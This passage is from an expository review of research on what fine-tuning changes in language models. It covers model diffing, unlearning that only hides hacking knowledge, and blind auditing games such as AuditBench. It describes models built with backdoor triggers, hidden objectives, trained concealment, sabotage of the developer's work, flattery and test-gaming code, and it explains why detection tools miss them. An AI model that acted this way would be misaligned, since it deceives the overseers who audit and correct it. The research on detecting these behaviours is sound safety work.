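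They also wanted models that had learned their abilities from data, so they pretrained a transformer with about 3 million parameters on strings generated by a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that repeatedly expand symbols into other symbols at random. The strings have a nested structure, a little like sentences, and came with instructions such as "count the a's in the last 40 positions". They varied the share of counting instructions that were about b's. When that share was 0.1%, the pretrained model counted b's correctly 27.1% of the time. When it was 10%, the model was correct 99.9% of the time. They then fine-tuned the models to count only b's, in strings where the number of b's was often or always one more than the number of a's.

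### Looking for the old ability

After fine-tuning, many of these models had stopped counting a's correctly. Jain and colleagues looked for the lost ability in several ways.

The first was pruning. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss L by roughly −w · ∂L/∂w, so they calculated w · ∂L/∂w for the old task and deleted the neurons or weights with the highest values. In models pretrained on data with few b's and fine-tuned at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and damaged the ability to count b's. In a compiled model fine-tuned on linked data, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on a's by more than 60 percentage points. Choosing what to delete is a kind of training, as it is in circuit probing, but deleting one weight could hardly create the ability to count.

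In the original compiled model, the attention heads attended only to a's. After fine-tuning on linked data, they still attended mostly to a's and little to the b's the model was supposed to count. Without the link, and at a learning rate of 10⁻², they learned to attend to b's but kept attending to a's as well.

Linear probes on the grammar models could usually still recover the number of a's. In the test texts, the number of a's wasn't linked to the number of b's, so a probe couldn't get it by counting the b's and subtracting one.

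Finally, Jain and colleagues introduced reverse fine-tuning, which retrains the fine-tuned model on its old task to measure how fast the ability returns. The ability to count a's returned within 100 to 1,000 steps if pretraining had taught the model to count both letters, and in about 3,000 steps if pretraining had included few b's. A model that had only ever learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn to count a's. The fine-tuned model's advantage is therefore large in the first case and modest in the second, where the pruning evidence for a wrapper is strongest.

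A smaller experiment gives better evidence because it involves no retraining. Jain and colleagues pretrained a model with three instruction tokens for counting, two of which appeared only with a's. They then fine-tuned it to count b's using the third. The fine-tuned model failed to count a's when given the third token, but it counted them perfectly when given either of the other two, provided that pretraining had included enough b's. Fine-tuning had changed when the model used its old ability, and changing the token was enough to make the model use it again. Jain and colleagues see this as a miniature jailbreak, in which a prompt gets around safety training.

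### Stories without twists

To try something closer to real language, Jain and colleagues pretrained models with 91 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories labelled with features such as "twist" or "bad ending". They fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists, then trained them to write twists again. A control model had never seen a twist in pretraining.

| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 | After 3,000 |
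|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on stories without twists | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| The same, with some stories falsely labelled as having a twist | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The percentages are the share of generated stories in which a classifier detected a twist. The first row is weak evidence of revival, because filtering out the twists had not removed the behaviour. The second row is a fairer test, since this model started level with the control and improved faster. However, all but one of the reported percentages are sixteenths, so each may be based on only 16 stories, and 56% against 31% would be nine stories against five. The measurements of loss are stronger evidence. On stories with twists, the fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached. Probes also found nearly as much information about twists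 after fine-tuning as before.

### When fine-tuning did more than add a wrapper

Jain and colleagues say that fine-tuning "rarely" alters a model's underlying abilities, but in their experiments, whether it does depends heavily on the learning rate and the data. The next table covers grammar models pretrained on texts with few b's and then fine-tuned for 10,000 steps on texts without the link.

| Learning rate | Accuracy on b's | Accuracy on a's |
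|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 27.1% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 51.8% | 29.0% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 99.8% | 10.2% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 100% | 9.5% |

At the two higher learning rates, the models learned to count b's almost perfectly, and they couldn't have done so by adding a constant to the number of a's, so this is best described as a new ability. At 10⁻⁴, pruning uncovered a wrapper only in models whose training texts all contained the link. Probes also recovered the number of a's less accurately after training at higher rates, especially in models that had seen few b's. After Jain and colleagues fine-tuned a compiled model at a rate of 10⁻¹, they could not revive its ability to count a's.

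A learning rate that preserves one ability can damage another. A second compiled model found the fifth-largest letter in a string by sorting the letters in its first block and selecting the fifth in its last. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it to find the letter at a different rank. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, fine-tuning changed only the selection step, and the model reached 91.1% accuracy. At 10⁻³, a rate that had left the counting mechanism intact, fine-tuning disrupted the sorting step, and the model reached only 28.5%.

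Fine-tuning is therefore likely to produce a wrapper when the training is gentle and a small change to an existing ability is enough to fit the data. Much real fine-tuning meets these conditions, which is why Jain and colleagues warn that a developer could accidentally remove a safety wrapper by fine-tuning on something apparently unrelated.

### Does this hold for large models?

The definition of a capability makes the conclusion easier to reach, because it counts an ability as kept even if the model doesn't use the information that a probe can read. For example, probes could read phrase boundaries from BERT, but the model didn't use them. But the definition would count an ability stored in a nonlinear form as lost. The pruning and instruction-token experiments don't depend on this definition, so they deserve more weight than the probes.

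The claim that old abilities survive fine-tuning has held up better in larger models than the claim that a few neurons hide them. When Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 to be less toxic, its toxic neurons survived, but the change that masked them was small and spread across the whole network.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested whether hidden abilities could be revived in models with about 7 billion parameters. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance without the password. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. This shows that a hidden ability can be recovered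 with little data. It doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning hides abilities instead of erasing them, because half of the locking data rewarded the model for keeping its abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues add that when fine-tuning undoes safety training, it isn't always clear whether the fine-tuning has uncovered an old ability or taught it again.

A related dispute is whether supervised fine-tuning teaches models much at all. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the dominant view as that it mostly brings out what pretraining taught, partly because about 1,000 examples can be enough to turn a base model into a decent assistant. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) found that the parts of the activations most associated with a given ability overlapped well above chance across different fine-tuned versions of the same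 Qwen or Llama model. This fits the view that abilities stay in the same place, though overlap in location doesn't show that the computation is the same.

The most direct evidence at scale suggests that the answer depends on the kind of training. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained to reason at length. They sorted the reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result, and for each kind found a vector that pushes the base model towards it. Then they let the base model write the answers. Wherever its next token differed from the reasoning model's, they added the vector for the kind of step the reasoning model was taking.

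In four models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered an average of 76% of the gap in accuracy on mathematics problems. In four models fine-tuned on another model's written reasoning, it recovered 11%. Two models built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model show the contrast on a benchmark called MATH500:

| Training | Base model | Base model with steering | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
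| Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| Imitating another model's reasoning | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly taught the models when to use steps they already knew, while imitation taught them new ones. Random vectors of the same size made the base model worse, so the particular directions mattered. But the reasoning model still decides where to steer and which vector to use. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that the low score for imitation could partly reflect a failure to find good vectors. The result for reinforcement learning is also weaker in larger models. On the two harder benchmarks, recovery was 83% to 107% in the two smaller models and 49% to 60% in the two larger ones.

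Learning to combine skills a model already has may amount to a new ability. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) used invented biographies to teach models two skills: recalling facts from training and using facts given in the prompt. Reinforcement learning then produced strategies that combined the two, but only if the model had already mastered both.

In experiments on three small models, Qu (2026, *Primitives and Paths*) found that some models could carry out every step of a task but did not improve under reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution for it to reward. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps fixed this. Qu argues that there is no general answer to whether reinforcement learning amplifies an old ability or creates a new one, and proposes measuring two things in the base model before training: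 how often it already solves the whole task when given many attempts, and how reliably it performs each step alone. First-attempt performance is a poor substitute for these measurements, because a hidden ability and a missing one can produce the same score (*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, 2026).

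## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model

To find out what fine-tuning added, researchers can compare a fine-tuned model with its base model and study only the differences, an approach called model diffing. Anthropic compares it to the diff tools that let programmers review the 50 lines that changed in a program without rereading the other million.

Fine-tuning changes nearly every weight in a neural network a little, so there is no short list of changes like the one from comparing two versions of a program. Researchers have to choose what to compare, and they have tried activations, learned features, weights and single neurons. Each comparison removes what the two models share, so the remaining differences are direct evidence about whether fine-tuning introduced a trait. In the hypothetical flattery example, the probe did about as well on the base model, so almost nothing would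 remain.

The comparison still includes everything that fine-tuning changed, including the effects of the training data's format and some general drift. A real difference can also have no effect on what the model writes, so showing that it matters requires an intervention.

### Averaging over unrelated text

The simplest method works surprisingly well. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a model and its fine-tuned version on the same 10,000 pieces of web text, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning data. At a middle layer, for each of the first five tokens, they computed the average difference

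δ̄ⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ [h_ft(xᵢ, j) − h_base(xᵢ, j)]

where h(xᵢ, j) is the activation at token j of text xᵢ. Each difference has a part that depends on the text and a part that is the same for every text. If the text-dependent parts are unrelated to one another, averaging 10,000 of them shrinks them about a hundredfold, and the constant part stands out.

They then turned this vector into words. One technique inserts it into a prompt that repeats a series of tokens, so that the model outputs whatever token the vector resembles. Another steers the fine-tuned model with the vector while it answers ordinary questions. For a Gemma model fine-tuned on documents with false facts about baking, the tokens included "Culinary". When this model was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about a method for baking cakes. For a Qwen model, the tokens included "cat", "tiger" and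 "kitty", although the model had acquired its preference for cats by training only on sequences of numbers.

The researchers wanted to avoid relying on their own reading of such clues, so they had an agent built on GPT-5 use them to work out what each of 33 model organisms had learned. A second model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally required identifying the broad topic, and higher grades required specifics.

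| What the agent had | Grade 2 or more | Grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 prompts to each model | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 prompts to each model | 39% | 1% |

The differences help, but they reveal the topic of the training data much more reliably than its content. If the company that suspects its assistant of flattery had trained it on conversations about broadband contracts, this method might well detect the topic but miss the flattery.

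The signal also seems to be partly a product of how researchers make model organisms. When every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by keeping its representation of cakes active all the time, because the data include no text on other subjects where this would raise the loss. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation in three models by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along δ̄ with the base model's. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three. On ordinary web text, loss fell in two, so the constant signal had been making their predictions worse there, as one would expect from overfitting. In the third, it rose slightly, about as much as it did for control directions.

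Mixing other text into the training data removes most of the traces of fine-tuning. The researchers kept 40,000 documents containing false facts and added varying amounts of web text. Adding 4,000 web texts already weakened the traces substantially, and with 40,000, the agent's average grade was at most 2 for every model. In a small Llama model, the first 4,000 texts reduced the traces to the baseline, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This effect on learning was much smaller in the other two models, so a model can learn a false fact without leaving a strong trace in its average activations.

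Broad training left even fewer readable traces. Minder and colleagues found minimal traces or none after chat training, and partial traces after fine-tuning on a moderately narrow domain. In another test they subtracted the pretrained model instead of the chat model, so the difference reflected all of the chat training as well as the false facts. The agent did about as well as before, which means the effects of the narrow fine-tuning dominated those of the far larger and more varied chat training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces* therefore gives good reason to distrust high scores on narrowly trained models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise argues that a model organism's interpretability depends strongly on how it was trained.

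### One dictionary for two models

Averaging also dilutes any change that appears only in particular contexts. If fine-tuning adds a signal of strength 5 on one text in a thousand, it contributes 0.005 to the average. Finding such signals requires a method that breaks up each activation separately, which is what a sparse autoencoder does. It is a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called its dictionary:

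h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here each d is a feature's direction, each f is how strongly the feature is active, and b is a constant. For any one token, nearly all the f's are zero. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts on which it is most active.

Training a separate autoencoder on each model would give two dictionaries with no guarantee that their entries match. Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers introduced the crosscoder in 2024 to get around this. It has a single set of strengths but gives every feature two directions, one for each model:

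h_base ≈ b_base + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ_base

h_ft ≈ b_ft + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ_ft

If a feature is useful for reconstructing only the fine-tuned model, its base direction should shrink to nothing. Writing ‖d‖ for the length of a direction, the score

Δⱼ = ½ [1 + (‖dⱼ_ft‖ − ‖dⱼ_base‖) / max(‖dⱼ_ft‖, ‖dⱼ_base‖)]

is 0.5 for a feature with equal lengths in both models, 1 for one that exists only in the fine-tuned model and 0 for one that exists only in the base model. The first crosscoders found a distinct group of features with scores near 1, and researchers guessed that these were concepts fine-tuning had introduced.

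Most of the features that seemed new probably weren't. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) traced the false "new" features to the term that keeps feature strengths sparse, which penalises each feature by fⱼ(‖dⱼ_base‖ + ‖dⱼ_ft‖). This penalty can produce them in two ways.

The penalty can erase a weak direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concept has length 2 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, that f is 1, and that the penalty is 0.5 per unit of length. For the base model, training minimises (0.2 − d)² + 0.5d, where d is the learned length, which gives d = 0. For the chat model, it minimises (2 − d)² + 0.5d, which gives d = 1.75. The feature's score is then exactly 1, even though the base model contains the concept at a tenth of its strength in the chat model.

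The crosscoder can also represent a shared concept as two features, one for each model. The training loss is exactly the same for one feature with a direction in each model as for two features with one direction each, so training doesn't favor the single shared feature, which is the accurate description. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which a "chat-only" feature and a "base-only" feature had identical directions.

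Their test for false features measures how well a chat-only direction explains the base model's activations. They find the multiple β of fⱼdⱼ_ft that comes closest to the base activations, do the same for the chat activations, and divide the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 means the concept is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Repeating the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error shows which of the two faults occurred.

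A crosscoder trained with the original penalty on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B had 3,176 features labelled chat-only, and most of them failed the test. To fix this, another crosscoder was trained without the penalty, keeping only the strongest features across each batch of text and setting the rest to zero. Fewer of its features were labelled chat-only, but most of those passed. Some become active when the user states something false, some when the user asks about the model's feelings, and several respond to different reasons for refusing a request.

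These results show that chat training does leave readable traces, but many of them appear only in conversation. About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the special tokens that separate one speaker's turn from the next. Ordinary web text doesn't contain those tokens, so an average over web text could hardly have detected these features.

Minder and colleagues also tested how much the chat-only features affect predictions. They added the features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the next-token predictions were from the real chat model's. Near the start of a response, the higher-scoring half of the 3,176 features they tested in the new crosscoder closed 50% of the gap, the lower-scoring half closed 6%, and the whole dictionary closed 78%. Over full responses, the whole dictionary closed only 59%,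 slightly less than the part of the activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. The dictionary is therefore missing much of what chat training changed, and the list of features doesn't show what is missing.

A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model now uses in different situations, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. This is a serious gap because fine-tuning can leave an old ability intact and change only the situations in which the model uses it, as in the counting experiments of Jain and colleagues.

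### Making small changes count

Crosscoders have the opposite problem with narrow fine-tuning. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) explain that a crosscoder is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, and a small change on a few tokens hardly affects the total error. The crosscoder therefore uses its limited number of active features to represent what the models have in common. The simple method presumably avoided this problem because averaging over thousands of texts can detect a constant signal that is negligible on any single token.

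Kassem and colleagues make the difference itself a target. If a is the base model's activation, b the fine-tuned model's and z the list of feature strengths, they add a loss term

L_Δ = ‖(b − a) − (W_ft − W_base) z_Δ‖²

where the columns of each W are the features' directions in that model, and z_Δ contains only features outside a group reserved for shared concepts. The shared group takes 20% of the dictionary and may not help with predicting the difference. To give the method more differences to learn from, the researchers have each model answer the same general prompts and then run both models on both sets of answers.

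They tested this on ten model organisms by steering with the three features in each that looked most specific to fine-tuning. These features could produce or suppress the trained behaviours. Earlier crosscoders found no features with comparable effects, while the simple average difference did about as well as the new method. One feature in the cat-loving model responded to cats together with numbers, which is a more specific clue than the word "cat" alone.

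By default, Kassem and colleagues included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training set when they had it. An outside investigator usually wouldn't have that data, but the paper reports that leaving it out made no qualitative difference. A larger concern is that their ten models belong to the same four families as the 33 models above, so the same overfitting may explain some of the method's success. The flattering assistant would be a harder test because it was trained on varied conversations.

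### When the measuring instrument exaggerates

How meaningful a dictionary's features look is a poor test of the dictionary, though researchers often use it. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and automated scoring rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. The random transformers had learned nothing, though their activations still reflected the statistics of their input text. An interpretable feature in a fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it in its computation.

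A dictionary can also make a change look larger or smaller than other measures do. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 separately on four tasks and compared its activations before and after. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, never fell below 0.96. But when Chopra passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, the similarity of the feature strengths was as low as 0.557. That value came from a late layer of the model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At an early layer of that model, the similarity was 0.874.

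Chopra reads the drop as evidence that fine-tuning rewrites narrow parts of the model and that raw similarity misses these changes. High raw similarity is indeed weak evidence that little has changed. If two vectors have equal length and a cosine of 0.96, the distance between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.96), or 28% of that length, a difference large enough that the model's behaviour could easily change. Cosines will also be high if all of a model's activations share a large common component, however much their other components differ.

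The drop in feature similarity could also be misleading. This autoencoder sets a feature to zero unless its input passes a threshold, so a small change in the activations can switch a feature on or off. It was also trained on the original model, so it may describe the fine-tuned one badly. Adding random vectors the size of the fine-tuning change to the original activations would show how much the features shift under a random change of that size. Without that comparison, 0.557 is hard to interpret.

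### What the shape of a weight change shows

The need for a noise baseline is clearest when comparing weights. Some researchers summarise fine-tuning by the rank of the weight update ΔW, roughly the number of independent directions it uses, on the theory that learning something specific would use few. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) fully fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 10,000 instruction examples and counted the directions at least 1% as strong as the strongest. By this measure the update looked almost like noise, because the count was 97% of the maximum, compared with 99.6% for the difference between two random initialisations, which is pure noise.

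A different measure gives nearly the opposite impression. If σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the strengths of the directions (the singular values of ΔW), then

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Suppose one direction has strength 10 and 99 others have strength 1. All 100 pass the 1% threshold, but the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest square, is (100 + 99)/100, or about 2. Altaf's real update had a stable rank 4.5 times lower than that of noise. Its strongest direction accounted for 4.2% of the sum of squares on average, against 0.6% for noise. Both measures were correct, because the update had a few strong directions and many weak ones.

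Even when the shape of an update can be distinguished from noise, it doesn't show what the model learned. In the same Qwen model, training on instructions gave a shape that didn't stand out from those given by training on Wikipedia or Python code. Preference training produced the same shape whether the labels were real or half of them had been swapped at random, which left no preference to learn. Training on Wikipedia text with its word order scrambled gave the most concentrated update of all. Even the difference between two released checkpoints that turned out not to share an initialisation looked like an ordinary fine-tuning update.

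Altaf also re-examined an argument that post-training must be superficial because it barely changes the effective rank of a model's full weights. A random update of the same size also leaves that rank almost unchanged, yet one such update cut a model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 60% to 5%. Updates of equal size can therefore affect behaviour very differently, and the rank can stay nearly the same even when the effect is severe.

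### Training a model to describe its own changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, gave up on summary statistics and trained a model to put a weight change into words. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, has three steps:

1. Make many fine-tuned versions M₁, M₂, … of one base model, each with a known change, and write down the right answer yᵢ to a question q such as "What topic have you been trained on?"
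2. Train a single LoRA adapter A that, when added to any of these versions, makes it give the right answer.
3. Add A to a fine-tuned model that it has never encountered, and ask the question.

The training loss is the usual one for supervised fine-tuning, except that the model underneath the adapter keeps changing:

L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | q; Mᵢ + A)

The adapter and the weight change are both added to the same base weights, so the order of addition doesn't matter. One can therefore also view the adapter as turning the base model into an interpreter that takes the unknown change as input. Goel and colleagues chose this design because a model can already use changes to its own weights, and the adapter only has to add the ability to report them.

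The main test used 4,760 models, each fine-tuned to favor a different topic only when the prompt began with a secret code. One Qwen model, for example, compared language models to star basketball players when the prompt began with its code and answered normally otherwise. The adapter was trained on 4,660 of the models and tested on the other 100. On a scale from 1 to 5, its guesses at the topic averaged 4.76. Another language model that guessed from the answers to 20 ordinary questions averaged 1.38, because those answers rarely revealed the topic. The adapter did about as well as a guesser given the secret code.

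It also worked with unfamiliar triggers. When an invisible character replaced the code, it scored 4.66 with the character at the start of the prompt and 4.58 with the character at a random position. An adapter trained only on rank-1 changes also worked on higher-rank LoRA changes. On full fine-tuning, its performance remained strong for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model but dropped noticeably for a Qwen model of the same size.

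In a second test, Goel and colleagues trained models on invented news stories that all expanded on one headline but didn't include it. The adapter was better at stating the headline than several alternatives, including asking the model for a story and summarising it.

This is the only method here that produces a description in plain sentences, but it gives no evidence from inside the network to support that description. The description has to be confirmed by testing the model's behaviour, which is hard if the behaviour depends on an unknown trigger. Every model in the main experiment had a hidden topic, so the adapter was not trained to report that a model had none. Training the adapter also requires thousands of examples of the same general kind of change. The company could make thousands of models with known social habits, including flattery, and train an adapter to identify the habit.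 But the experiments so far concern changes that researchers planted deliberately, so they don't show whether that adapter would detect flattery picked up by accident from real customer conversations.

### Comparing neurons one at a time

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so neuron 2,760 in a given layer of the fine-tuned model began as neuron 2,760 in the same layer of the base model. Researchers can therefore compare the two directly, without training a dictionary or an adapter. Few did so, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

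In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that this worry comes from studying only what activates a neuron. They look instead at the vector the neuron writes to the residual stream. One neuron in a Llama model affects the answers to two unrelated questions, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

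*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, and also finds that a model needs few of its neurons on any one token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the figures for this second finding come from a single model. It tests 23 open models and finds that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. The largest Gemma 3 needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. So even if each neuron is readable, the list of neurons to read grows with the model. Fine-tuning itself can also make the list long, as it did in the toxicity experiments of Yang and colleagues.

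Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model and used the changes to find neurons responsible for planted backdoors and other trained behaviours. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This agrees with the box-tracking and counting studies and explains why descriptions of the base model's neurons remain useful after fine-tuning. Giving such readings to an AI auditor also helped it identify hidden behaviours.

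Their other case study examined 23 public checkpoints that developers had trained with various "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to remove dangerous knowledge about hacking. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, gives the main figures. On a multiple-choice test with 1,987 questions, some of the checkpoints scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the lettered options and compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the text of the answers. In 14 of the 23, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the model had got right before unlearning.

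A better behavioural test of the models' outputs was enough to reveal that first sign of surviving knowledge. Examining the neurons helped to show how the methods had hidden it. According to 凤凰网, one group of methods works like a backdoor triggered by hacking text, which scrambles the model's internal computation. This group includes the methods that looked most successful on the standard test. In another group, the right answer seems to form in the middle layers and get suppressed near the output, where training had amplified, often by a factor of 3 to 50, neurons that are active on all text.

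Interventions support this account. In several models, returning a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought some of the suppressed answers back to first place. For two of the methods, the researchers removed a single direction along which unlearning had shifted the activations on hacking questions. The share of questions with the correct answer in first place rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. A random disturbance would be very unlikely to restore so many correct answers, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

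The remaining nine checkpoints may have lost the knowledge or still contain it in a form this test can't detect. Retraining is another way to check for remaining knowledge. In 2024, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove, then tested the models on others that couldn't be inferred from the first set. Accuracy on the second set returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

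## Blind tests on models with hidden behaviours

In an auditing game, one team trains a trait into a model, and a second team, which doesn't know what the trait is, has to find it. This removes the advantage researchers have when they look for a trait they trained in themselves and already know which clues matter. Because the first team knows the answer, it can score the second team's conclusions. It can also test whether a tool helps by giving it to only some of the investigators.

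In the best-known game, from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by Marks and colleagues, four teams investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the hidden aim of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. To win, a team had to identify the aim behind all the odd behaviours, not just notice one of them. Three teams did so.

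### From human teams to agents

People differ in skill, and each person can play a given game only once because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic's researchers therefore had an AI agent play the same game. It could chat with the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent won 13% of the time, and one common problem was that it fixated on an early hypothesis. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, they won 42% of the time. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar target.

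Winning depended mainly on interpretability tools and data search, and the two overlapped. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) that agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one trained on text without the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching the training data. A developer who has the data can search it directly, so these wins are weak evidence that studying the network alone would have revealed the aim.

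Investigators can sometimes identify a sabotaging model without looking inside it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three Claude models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless models. An automated tester held thousands of conversations with the models, and a researcher then had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly. The tester's summaries and average scores revealed only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including explicit statements of intent, but this evidence was easy to miss among thousands of other transcripts.

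### AuditBench

Testing a tool on a single target can't show whether it works in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 targets, built from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using LoRA. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user, deferring to users who are wrong, inventing citations about AI safety, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

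There are four models for each behaviour, because the researchers combined two ways of instilling it with two ways of discouraging confession. They instilled it with one of these datasets:

- 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations
- 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which researchers observed the behaviour

At this stage, according to Sheshadri and colleagues, models trained on demonstrations admitted to the behaviour on about 9% of test prompts, and those trained on documents on about 51%. A second round of training made the models less likely to confess. The weaker version used only examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The stronger version also used confessions as examples of what to avoid, and it cut the confession rates to about 1% and 2% respectively.

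The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target in all 13 settings and had one extra tool in 12 of them. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any guess matched the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran each setting 16 times on every model.

Some of the tools were black-box, meaning they didn't use the target's activations. The agent could write the first words of the target's answer, have the target write the user's message instead of a reply, or have it continue plain text. In the batch versions of these three tools, a second model wrote up to 100 varied inputs and returned all the results together. The white-box tools were a sparse autoencoder, two kinds of steering, the logit lens (which reads a middle layer's activation as if it came from the last layer) and activation oracles, which describe activations in words.

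| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate, all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text continuation, in batches | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, in batches | 53.2% |
| Chosen first words, in batches | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, one input at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped only on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. Agents averaged 46.9% on these targets across the five tools, compared with 40.2% with chat alone. On models trained from demonstrations, with the same training against confession, the rate was about 34% with or without white-box tools. After the stronger training against confession, agents with white-box tools did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than agents that could only chat. No tool of any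 kind added more than 2.1 points on the hardest targets, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training.

Text continuation reached 86.6% on the easiest targets. These models had learned their behaviour from plain documents, so asking them for plain text probably led them to produce similar documents. The tool seems to have worked by recovering training data, like the sparse autoencoder in the earlier game.

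The results are mildly encouraging for the company with the flattering assistant. The agent reliably found flattery through chat alone, because these models flatter users in ordinary answers. Deference to users who are wrong was harder to find. The agent identified it in 17 of 64 runs with chat alone and in 41 of 64 when it could read the automated tester's results, which came from longer conversations. The company should probably start with varied, multi-turn conversations before trying methods that require activations.

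### Evidence that didn't help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour, without involving the agent. Some tools that did well on this check did not improve the agent's success rate.

The agent often hardly used these tools. In two thirds of the runs where it could make the target continue plain text, it never did. When it could choose the first words of the target's answer, it often picked words the target would probably have produced anyway. The batch versions helped so much because the agent no longer had to make these decisions.

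Other tools distracted the agent. Steering towards honesty made the target models report faults they didn't have, which the agent then spent its time investigating. Agents that read the automated tester's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them.

The agent also had trouble getting from a clue to the right hypothesis. One target writes code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Another target becomes drastically more cheerful as a conversation goes on. The summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

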